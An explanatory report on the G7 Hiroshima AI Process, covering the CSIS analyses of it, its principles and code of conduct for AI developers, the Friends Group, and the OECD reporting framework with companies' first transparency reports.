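# Hideki Tomoshige and CSIS analysis of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

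## Who Hideki Tomoshige is, and who wrote the CSIS analysis

The Hiroshima AI Process is a voluntary international framework for organizations that develop advanced artificial intelligence. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, launched it in May 2023 after its leaders met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency, according to the *AI Diplomacy* page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It now consists of a set of principles, a code of conduct for developers, a group of supporting countries and a scheme for companies to report publicly on their own practices.

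Hideki Tomoshige is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit policy research organization in Washington. He works in its Renewing American Innovation program, which studies how the United States can stay technologically competitive. According to his CSIS biography, he works on quantum technology, semiconductors, regional innovation hubs and other science and technology policy. He has also written about reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government body that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Before joining the program, he researched economic security and cybersecurity policy for a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament. He holds a law degree from Keio University and a master's degree from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies.

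Two papers from early 2026 are fairly representative of Tomoshige's work. In CSIS's *Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration* (March 2026), Tomoshige and Shruti Sharma argue that the United States leads in both supercomputers and quantum computers but trails Europe and Japan in joining the two. Their evidence is mostly a count of projects. Eight European centers are working to install quantum machines beside their supercomputers, and Japan is linking several machines into a national platform, while American efforts remain small. Tomoshige and Sharma concede that commercially useful quantum computing could be a decade or more away, but see that uncertainty as a reason to hedge by investing now. In CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* (January 2026), Tomoshige and Phillip Singerman trace China's position to more than twenty years of state funding. They divide the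 field into five areas, and AI appears within one of them as "quantum AI". The papers' discussion of international rules concerns technical standards, such as China's separate search for encryption methods that can withstand quantum computers.

Tomoshige's CSIS author page shows only his ten latest items (March to October 2026), none of them on AI governance. An older piece may exist, but unless one is found, there is no basis for attributing any view on the Hiroshima AI Process to him. When his own program published a commentary on the Trump administration's AI plan in July 2025, the twelve bylines on CSIS's *Renewing American Innovation* page did not include his.

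### The CSIS authors who did write on it

Most of the CSIS work on the process came from a different part of the organization, the Wadhwani AI Center, and CSIS credits more of it to Hiroki Habuka than to anyone else. The main items, in order of date, are these:

- **26 April 2023.** The CSIS AI Council, a group made up largely of chief executives and academics, published *Advancing Cooperative AI Governance at the 2023 G7 Summit*. As CSIS (2023) announced, the council wanted G7 leaders to settle on common terms, develop technical standards together and adopt principles that would lead to mutual recognition of their rules.
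- **6 June 2023.** Habuka examined two statements from that year's G7 meetings in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, and found agreement on values alongside very different approaches to law.
- **15 April 2024.** Gregory C. Allen, who then directed the Wadhwani center, interviewed Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had led the G7's digital working group in 2023. The notice for CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024) also points to a report from the center on how to advance the code of conduct during Italy's G7 presidency.
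- **24 May 2024.** Habuka and David U. Socol de la Osa published CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, the main CSIS analysis of the process, in which they compare the code of conduct with the rules of the G7 members and suggest how to develop it.
- **June 2025.** Tagui Ichikawa wrote about Japan's AI strategy as a whole, with the process as one part of it, for the CSIS Japan Chair: Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*.
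- **9 October 2025.** Habuka returned to the subject in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, by which time governments had come to see AI as a matter of national security and economic competitiveness as well as product safety.

Habuka also wrote about Japan's domestic approach in February 2023, before the summit, and again in February 2025. Allen interviewed him at a CSIS event the following month.

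Several of these people have ties to the policy they describe. Habuka is a former official of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, where he worked on AI and digital governance and was a lead author of government white papers. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University, runs a company called Smart Governance and represents Japan's largest association for AI governance. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, co-chaired the AI Council with Julie Sweet, the chief executive of Accenture, so people whose companies would be affected by the rules helped draft the advice. The Japanese government paid for at least part of the Iida event. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, and a former official may well understand the documents better than an outsider would. But the analysis comes from people broadly sympathetic to Japan's approach, and a reader who wants to know whether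 the process has changed what companies do needs other evidence as well.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa published the main report three weeks after the launch of the Friends Group, the countries and regions that support the process, and almost nine months before companies could file reports under the scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They could therefore assess the design and promise of the process, but had no company reports under the OECD scheme to examine.

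### The G7, its rotating presidency and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no court, legislature or permanent secretariat, and its statements do not become law in any member country. Each year a different member takes over the presidency, hosts the summit and does much to set the agenda. A project that begins under one presidency therefore depends on the next to continue it.

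Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 leaders committed to the process in May, and their digital and technology ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which contains the principles and the code, on 1 December. Italy took over the presidency in 2024 and made spreading and implementing the code one of its priorities, according to the British government's publication of the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). During Italy's presidency, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organizations applied the code. The resulting Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

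The OECD is an intergovernmental organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and much of its value to the G7 comes from its having a permanent staff, based in Paris. It was involved well before 2024. Its 2019 AI Principles set out the ideas of fairness, transparency, accountability and safety that the G7 later took up, and Habuka noticed that the G7 statements of 2023 mentioned the OECD more often than any other organization. OECD staff also wrote the background study of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) for the Comprehensive Policy Framework. In a July 2025 presentation, Iida (2025) listed himself as chair of both the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and the Friends Group, and as special policy adviser at a Japanese ministry.

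Habuka and Socol de la Osa argue that an agreement among so few governments matters because most of the global companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and because the members' shared commitment to democracy lets them address human rights as well as safety. A smaller forum can agree on more, but it has less claim to speak for every country whose companies build these systems. China, which Ichikawa calls an AI superpower, is not a G7 member, though it did sign the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that came out of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

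### Soft law

Soft law is guidance that carries no legal penalty but may still shape conduct. Hard law is legally binding, so a company that breaks the European Union's AI Act can face a fine. The Hiroshima code is soft law, as are most of the AI principles that governments and international bodies issued in the years before it. Habuka explains in CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* that he uses "regulation" for both kinds, so when he describes Japanese regulation of AI he may mean guidelines that no authority enforces.

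Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways in which soft law, such as a voluntary code, can have practical effects even though it is not itself enforceable. A company may follow a code as good corporate governance, or because its managers expect binding rules later and want to prepare early. The parties to a private contract can also refer to the code. If a hospital writes it into an agreement to buy an AI system, for example, the developer then owes the hospital the steps in the code, although no statute requires them. The code may also play a part in civil liability. A judge deciding whether a developer was careless needs some picture of what a careful developer does, and could look to a code that the G7 governments have endorsed. Whether a code has had any of these effects in a particular case is a separate question, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa say there is no guarantee that anyone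 will follow such documents.

Japan has also favored this approach at home. Ichikawa describes it as encouraging voluntary efforts by businesses through nonbinding government guidelines instead of binding rules across all sectors, and gives several reasons for it. The Japanese public worries less than Western publics about a future AI threatening humanity, so there is little pressure for strict precautionary rules. Such rules are also hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and officials fear that rigid law would hold back innovation. Japan does legislate for particular uses. For instance, it changed its road safety rules to allow unmanned vehicles on public roads. It also passed a general AI Act in May 2025, but this "basic law" sets out the government's direction and other parties' responsibilities without adding penalties. Kyoko Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*,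 prefers to call the combination a hybrid of soft and hard law.

Ichikawa acknowledges that guidelines help with unintended harms, mainly at large companies, but often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that malicious actors will ignore them. Ichikawa thinks the approach may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their relationship with government. This is a problem for an international code modeled on similar thinking, because a developer in California or Paris has no such relationship with Tokyo. If Ichikawa's explanation is right, soft law needs some other source of pressure abroad, such as customers, investors, courts or the prospect of legislation.

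### Interoperability

The other recurring idea in the CSIS work is interoperability, the degree to which steps that satisfy one country's AI rules also count under another's. It is a more modest aim than harmonization, in which countries adopt the same rules. Habuka stresses that the G7 did not attempt harmonization in 2023. It was hardly possible then, because the European Union and Canada were working toward comprehensive, binding laws, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors.

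Habuka's example is the phrase "risk-based", which all the members accepted. In the EU's AI Act, it means sorting systems into four categories by their purpose and who uses them. Social scoring by governments is an unacceptable risk, and systems for critical infrastructure count as high-risk. In the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it means assessing each system separately by how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. A company could carefully assess a power grid system under the US framework and conclude that the chance of failure was tiny, but the system could still be high-risk under the EU's rules because of its purpose, and the company would have to do the work twice.

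While the G7 was still negotiating, researchers at the University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives distinguished interoperability through standards from interoperability between frameworks in *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* (2023) (roughly, "Toward the Responsible Deployment of AI"). Standards are shared technical specifications, such as an agreed method of measuring how accurately a system classifies data, which allows an auditor in one country to interpret a test from another. Interoperability between frameworks concerns the rules themselves and requires governments to respect one another's ways of governing AI even where these differ.

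Progress on standards does not automatically bring progress on rules. Habuka points out that the G7 statements of 2023 did not explain the link between standards and regulation. If a country's regulators and courts do not recognize an international standard, a company that meets it may still have to satisfy a different local requirement. Fairness and accountability are especially hard to standardize because they depend on social judgments as well as measurements. The Hiroshima code is mainly a framework, a common text that countries can refer to or build into their own laws while keeping their different legal systems.

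Japan also has a diplomatic reason to care about this. Ichikawa argues that Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or lead global standardization as the European Union does, so it works for agreement on core principles that will connect the others' rules. As the only Asian member of the G7, it can also counter the suspicion that such principles are merely Western. Ichikawa concludes that Japan's AI governance strategy focuses more on interoperability than on reducing the risks of AI at home. The two aims can support each other, but while interoperable rules spare companies duplicate work, how much they protect the public depends on what they require.

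## What the 2023 principles and code ask of AI developers

The G7 took a little over six months to settle what the Hiroshima documents would require. In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 (2023) leaders told ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and hold discussions by the end of the year. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international public-private partnership, would help. The leaders suggested that the group could discuss governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but they did not yet ask for a code of conduct.

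On 7 September, the G7 digital and technology ministers expanded the plan by committing to write principles and a code for developers of advanced AI (G7, 2023). They described the code as one of the most urgent priorities for global society because the technology was improving so fast. They also listed ten candidate principles, all of which appear in some form in the final text. None of the ten dealt with training data, though the ministers said they were still considering copyright and data protection.

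The G7 softened the eleventh principle, on data, after publishing its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The draft called for "data input controls and audits" and would have had developers commit to safeguards on personal data, copyrighted material and any data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The final principle omits audits and harmful capabilities, and only encourages developers to manage the quality of their data. Japan's public consultation on the draft ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles for Organisations Developing Advanced AI*. The leaders released the final text on 30 October, so comments from the last six days came too late to affect it.

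In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, issued on 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the 11 Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. They called on developers to commit to the Code and told ministers to finish a wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed the Framework on 1 December. The background note on the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, dates the whole Framework to 30 October, but the principles for all AI actors and the project-based cooperation were added in December.

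### The four parts of the Framework

The Framework begins with a background study, the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which presents G7 members' answers to a questionnaire on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The OECD describes it as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. Members' concerns included transparency, intellectual property, fairness and security, and the benefits they hoped for included higher productivity and better healthcare. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, told parliamentarians in October 2023 that disinformation was the members' top concern and privacy their third (openparliament.ca, 2023).

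The second part is the Guiding Principles. In their statement of 1 December, the G7 (2023) ministers applied the 11 developer principles to "all AI actors", which includes the businesses that deploy AI systems and the people who use them, even if the systems are open-source. This was a modest change, since the October text already said that the principles should apply to all actors where applicable. The ministers also accepted that only developers can carry out some of the principles. For example, a hospital that buys access to a chatbot can report the chatbot's failures, but it can't secure the underlying model.

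The ministers then added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. It asks everyone to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. It also encourages them to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities. Developers already had a similar task under the ninth principle, which mentions support for digital literacy, so the twelfth mainly extends that responsibility to deployers and users.

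The third part, the Code of Conduct, covers only the original 11 principles and is meant only for organizations that develop advanced AI, which can include universities and public bodies as well as companies.

The last part, project-based cooperation, is the least developed. The ministers backed the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, an effort by the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and others to test ideas for countering disinformation. They also welcomed projects that a planned GPAI center in Tokyo would support. They hoped this work would help evaluate ways to trace where content came from and label what AI had made. The only two joint initiatives they listed were an arrangement on AI between the United States and the European Union and a partnership among American, British and Canadian aid donors.

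### The 11 actions

Each action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has nearly the same heading as the matching principle, usually with more detail beneath it. Under the code, developers should match their effort to the level of risk and apply the actions at every stage, from design to use. The G7 numbers the actions from 1 to 11 without grouping them. The three groups below come from the CSIS report by Habuka and Socol de la Osa.

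**Risk management and governance (actions 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 11).** Developers should find and reduce risks throughout a system's life (action 1). After release, they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and respond to them (action 2). The Code suggests making it easy for outsiders to report problems, for instance by paying "bounties" to people who find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

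Under action 5, developers should write, publish and regularly update their policies for managing risk, decide who is accountable for them and train staff to follow them. Their privacy policies should cover what users type and what the system produces. Action 6 concerns security, especially that of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the Code, developers should therefore keep the weights in a secure environment, limit who has access and set up a program to detect insider threats.

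Action 7 asks developers to help people recognize AI-generated content, through watermarks or other means. The attached data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The October draft had no exception for technical difficulty, but the final principle and the Code both apply only "where technically feasible".

Action 11, on training data, encourages developers to reduce harmful bias, keep systems from revealing confidential information and respect copyright. The Code is weaker on transparency than the principle it is meant to spell out. The eleventh principle in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* reads "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported". The Code lists transparency only as one of the measures that "could" be appropriate, which gives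 little help to a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books.

**Stakeholder engagement (actions 3 and 4).** Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, setting out what the system can do, where it fails and which uses are inappropriate. The report should be clear enough for deployers and users to act on. Under action 4, developers should also share information with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, although developers may protect their intellectual property.

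The Code sets no standard format for transparency reports or incident reports, and no deadline for reporting an incident. Habuka and Socol de la Osa recommended a common template for transparency reports and a clear format for sharing information about incidents. Without a common template, two companies' transparency reports may differ too much for readers to compare their systems.

**Ethical and societal considerations (actions 8, 9 and 10).** Under action 8, developers should prioritize research on safety, security and social harms, and invest in tools that reduce the risks. The topics range from protecting children to limiting environmental damage. Under action 9, they should prioritize systems that address major problems in areas such as climate change, health and education. Under action 10, they are encouraged to help write international technical standards for testing, cybersecurity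 and watermarks, and to use those standards where appropriate.

It would be hard to show that a company had failed to follow any of the actions in this last group. A developer with one small health project could say it was following action 9, because the Code doesn't specify how much of a developer's money or computing power a "priority" should get.

### A close reading of action 1

Under the first principle, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both their own testers and independent outsiders. The principle lists red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as one possible method. Developers should fix the problems they find, aiming to ensure that the system does not pose "unreasonable risks". They should also try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out how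 a problem arose.

The Code repeats all of this and adds some practical instructions. Developers should document their testing and keep the documentation up to date. They should test in secure environments and at several points in the system's life, particularly before release. The Code also names seven areas of risk to consider:

- help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
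- offensive hacking, with the caveat that the same abilities can be useful for defense
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and society, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
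- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

This goes well beyond the May communiqué, in which the leaders named disinformation but not weapons or self-copying models. One influence may have been the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July. The American developer Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* that the Code built on those commitments and extended them beyond the United States.

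Suppose a company's testers find, before release, that a model gives a novice some useful help toward making a biological weapon. Under action 1, the company should record the finding and take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk. It might retrain the model, block certain requests or restrict access to approved customers. It might also conclude that the help adds little to what is available in a library, and release the model unchanged. The Code doesn't specify how much help is too much. The preamble says that developers should not release systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but the G7 provides no measure of "substantial" either. Two companies with identical test results could therefore make opposite decisions and both plausibly say they had followed action 1.

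The Code also lets each company design its own tests and decide which outsiders take part and how long they have. Developers commit to pay attention to the seven listed risks only "as appropriate". Action 1 is therefore most useful as a checklist. It would give a company that had never thought about self-copying models a reason to do so, and a critic could fairly ask why the company's published tests left them out.

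### No threshold, no penalties and no required test results

The Code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced generative systems and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The October draft referred to "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI", so the final wording is narrower, but it still has no technical cutoff. Habuka and Socol de la Osa say a cutoff could be based on the amount of computation used in training, the size and quality of the dataset, or the kinds of input and output a system handles. They think the G7 probably left the definition open so that it could adapt as the technology changed.

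That is a reasonable motive, since a figure chosen in 2023 might well have needed revision within a year or two. But a company near the boundary can decide for itself whether the Code applies. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the Code still covers a system as it ages. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 no longer is, but people may still be using it, and action 2 is supposed to cover problems that appear after release.

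The Code is soft law, so it carries no penalties. The G7 describes it as guidance for developers while governments work out more lasting or detailed rules. The G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools, which led to the OECD's questionnaire for companies. In June 2025, CAIDP told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged it to turn the principles into enforceable law.

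The Code also does not require a developer to publish any particular test result. Under action 3, transparency reports "should include, for example" details of safety evaluations and results of red-teaming. Because these are only examples, a company could describe its testing in general terms, leave out an embarrassing result and still claim to have reported on the system.

In its account of the process, the Government of Japan explains that both texts are somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on them. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" to have included as much detail as the Code does. The seven risk areas give his view some support, since they are much more concrete than a general call for safety. However, Habuka and Socol de la Osa concluded that the Code was not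 specific enough to be useful as practical guidance, in a report funded by Microsoft, one of the companies to which the Code is addressed.

The G7 called both texts "living documents" and promised to update them as necessary, so it could have added detail after the first agreement. But CAIDP's list of the main documents, which runs to spring 2026, includes no revised Code. In 2026, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still presented the 2023 texts as the Framework's major components.

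## How the Friends Group and the OECD company reports work

After agreeing on the Code, the G7 tried to get more governments to support it and more companies to explain publicly how they apply it. Japan leads the work with governments through the Friends Group, and the OECD runs the Reporting Framework for companies.

### The Friends Group and its partners

Japan's then prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CSIS. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) lists 56 members a year later, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam but not China. By March 2026 the group had 66, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

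Teramura and Iida explain that members of the Friends Group "are expected to support the spirit" of the Guiding Principles and the Code, but they don't have to write either text into law, press their own companies to follow it or account for what they have done. They meet mostly to exchange information. Officials from about 40 countries came to the first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025. The second, also in Tokyo, on 15 and 16 March 2026, drew 34 of the 66 members, and nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank. The growth in membership is therefore better evidence that governments are willing to be associated with the process than that they are acting on it.

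At the 2025 meeting, the group also launched the Partners' Community, a voluntary body for companies, international organizations and nonprofits. It had 16 founding members, according to CAIDP, which later joined, and 38 members by March 2026. Members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The partners are supposed to help member governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage AI developers in each country to file reports. Some of the companies the Code addresses are therefore also advising governments on it.

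### The Action Plan of March 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its Action Plan 2026 at the end of the second Tokyo meeting. The plan lists projects that members and partners intend to carry out voluntarily over the following year. One half concerns AI governance and the other "social deployment", or putting AI to use.

Under governance, the OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry lead workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework. About a dozen other organizations, including Egypt's communications ministry, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, run seminars or training sessions. The Japanese ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that has filed its own reports, lead a joint study of interoperability between the process and members' own frameworks. Singapore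 also plans to work with Japan to map the Code to the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which could show developers in the region where the two overlap.

To support deployment, the World Bank and the Japanese ministry will hold "AI Academy" courses in Japan for Friends Group members, covering skills, infrastructure, small AI and applications in many languages. Japan's aid agency plans to expand an online course for countries of the Global South. The deployment half of the plan probably matters more to many of the newer members, which are more likely to use other countries' advanced models than to build their own.

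The entries differ in how much new work they include. SaferAI committed to a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modeling large-scale risks from advanced AI, and Adobe proposed a seminar later that year on content credentials, which record where an image or other file came from. Anthropic's entry lists material the company already publishes, and Google's mostly restates existing commitments. The plan has no overall budget and assigns nobody to check whether the projects happen.

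### From the G7's request to a questionnaire

The Reporting Framework goes back to the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, in which G7 ministers committed to finding ways to monitor how organizations apply the Code. The G7 asked the OECD for help, and together they drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society groups. The OECD tested the draft with 20 organizations in ten countries between July and 6 September 2024, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*. The participants, none of which came from France or Italy, included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that specialize in AI compliance and auditing.

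The OECD spent the rest of the year designing an online form and comparing the draft with other reporting schemes to cut duplication. The G7 agreed on the final questions in December, two months before the framework opened.

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each tied to particular actions in the Code:

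| Section | Questions | Code actions | An example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organization defines and classifies risks |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which kinds of test results its public documents include |
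| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | How it shares information about incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | How it supports research on security, bias and disinformation |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Whether it supports digital literacy programs |

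Only one of the 39 questions is a plain yes-or-no question, about whether the organization uses incident reports to help identify risks. Organizations can answer most of the others with a description of any length, in their own words. These questions are mainly about practices and policies. In the third section, for example, a company is asked whether its public documents include the results of red-teaming, but not for the results themselves, so it can omit an embarrassing result, just as it can under the Code.

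The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing the form takes three to four hours. This is more plausible for Anthropic's 10-page first report than for Microsoft's 60-page one. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give these lengths in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They also found that the organizations interpreted the task differently. Of the 24 reports they examined, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on specific models.

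### What the OECD checks

To take part, an organization must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or one that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organizations could not file reports, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, although three might qualify through their EU membership. Thailand was also among the 13. Two months later, its foreign ministry agreed to help lead workshops on the framework.

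An organization must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. "Not applicable" is a common answer. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the staff then verify that the organization comes from an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. They may ask for supporting information, which stays private, but the rules don't require them to.

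The OECD publishes each report in full on its AI website, under the reporting organization's name. It also lists participants that commit to the Code under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process), but warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. According to the OECD's *Browse Reports* page, taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework either. A company may still save some work by reusing material from the questionnaire elsewhere.

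An organization must renew its report at least once a year or risk losing its place on the brand list. It can also lose its place by ignoring requests for more information, giving inaccurate answers or acting contrary to what it reported. Because the OECD doesn't check the answers, a customer, journalist or former employee would probably have to discover an inaccuracy first.

### Who reported in the first round

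Accounts of the first round give different totals, mostly because they count up to different dates. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports, gives a total of 19, which matches the number on the OECD's list dated between 15 February and 23 April 2025. CAIDP counts 17, leaving out two very small organizations. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, added the twentieth report in May. Four more in the autumn brought the total to the 24 that Bogen and colleagues studied, and the Indian company Infosys added the 25th and last report of the round on 29 December.

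Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral AI did not report, and no Chinese company appears on the list. Of the 24 organizations in the study by Bogen and colleagues, nine were Japanese, seven were American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. No organization from Britain, France or Italy took part, although all three countries belong to the G7 and Italy held the presidency when the OECD designed the framework. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that advised on the framework filed a report.

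University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants about their motives and published the findings in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Some companies wanted to show governments that they were ready for future regulation. Others were writing for the general public or for business customers, who need to know who is responsible for which risks. Many said that preparing the report had been as useful as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and on who did what. All 11 had chosen to submit reports, so the interviews can't explain why companies such as Meta stayed out.

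### What the OECD found in the answers

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito examined the reports of 20 organizations subject by subject. They relied on the organizations' descriptions of themselves, so a practice they call common is one that many organizations say they follow.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also presents the main findings. Many organizations reported using red-teaming and AI-assisted tools to look for risks, and combining numerical measures with expert judgment. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and used more advanced evaluation methods. Organizations described several layers of security, such as filtering training data, releasing systems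 in stages and moderating outputs.

How much a company discloses publicly depends partly on its customers. Companies that serve consumers tend to publish "model cards" or "system cards", documents that describe what a system can do and how its developer tested it. Companies that sell to other businesses mainly disclose this information in contracts, which outsiders usually can't read. Organizations often worked with governments and academics, but less with civil society groups.

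The clearest gap between the Code and reported practice concerned action 7, on identifying AI-generated content. Most organizations used their policies or product design to tell users that they were dealing with AI. Larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials, but adoption remained limited. Marking the content itself matters because a notice in an image generator informs only the person using it, not people who later see the picture on social media.

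Participants also wanted clearer guidance, simpler formats and separate questions for different kinds of organization. They objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part.

### Anthropic's answer on risk identification

The first question on the form is how an organization defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The wording comes from the first principle, which does not define "unreasonable", so a company can use its answer to say which risks it considers unreasonable.

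Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has eight answers on risk identification. Seven only direct the reader to the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. One of these is a single sentence pointing to the Hub's "Risk Identification" section. The eighth answer, on incident reports, is "yes".

On the Hub, where its report directs readers, Anthropic explains that it tries to identify a wide range of risks and deals with catastrophic ones under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the company adds security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic answers a few questions directly in the report, saying, for instance, that all staff learn about the policy when they join and that the company has signed an agreement with other developers to share information about threats.

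In the report itself, Anthropic does not say which risks it considers unreasonable, where the thresholds lie or whether a test has ever led it to delay a release. Some of this may be in the linked documents, but the OECD publishes only the answers. If Anthropic rewrites the Hub, the links in the April 2025 report will lead to different text, and readers will need an archived copy to find the company's original answer. The answer still passes all the OECD's checks if the links work.

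OpenAI filed its report the same evening and answered the same question in its own words. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company says it tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to record how capable a model is and how much risk remains after safeguards. A "High" capability score means that the model needs sufficient safeguards. Readers can see the outline of OpenAI's method without visiting another site, and they have a dated record to compare with later reports. The OECD has not verified OpenAI's description of its method or Anthropic's description of its own.

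### Version 2.0

The OECD began piloting a revised questionnaire with organizations from seven countries in March 2026 and launched it in Paris on 28 May, during France's G7 presidency. According to OECD (2026), the new form is simpler and more structured, and organizations answer the questions most relevant to their role as a model developer, application developer or deployer. It also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Organizations can link their answers to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that others can see which tools they use.

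The OECD aimed the revision particularly at small and medium-sized firms, few of which had taken part. Only six of the 24 organizations in the Bogen study had fewer than 250 employees. Small firms have fewer people for paperwork, and many of the original questions were written for organizations that trained their own models. A ten-person company that builds a scheduling tool on another company's model may know little about the training data. Even TELUS Digital, a large company, had marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

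Wider reporting also has an economic motive. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said in its press release that it would contribute to the adoption of AI in firms of all sizes. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, but version 2.0 of the reporting framework is also for companies that use AI in ordinary business. More reports will show how AI governance works across the economy, but they won't necessarily reveal more about the few companies whose models pose the largest risks.

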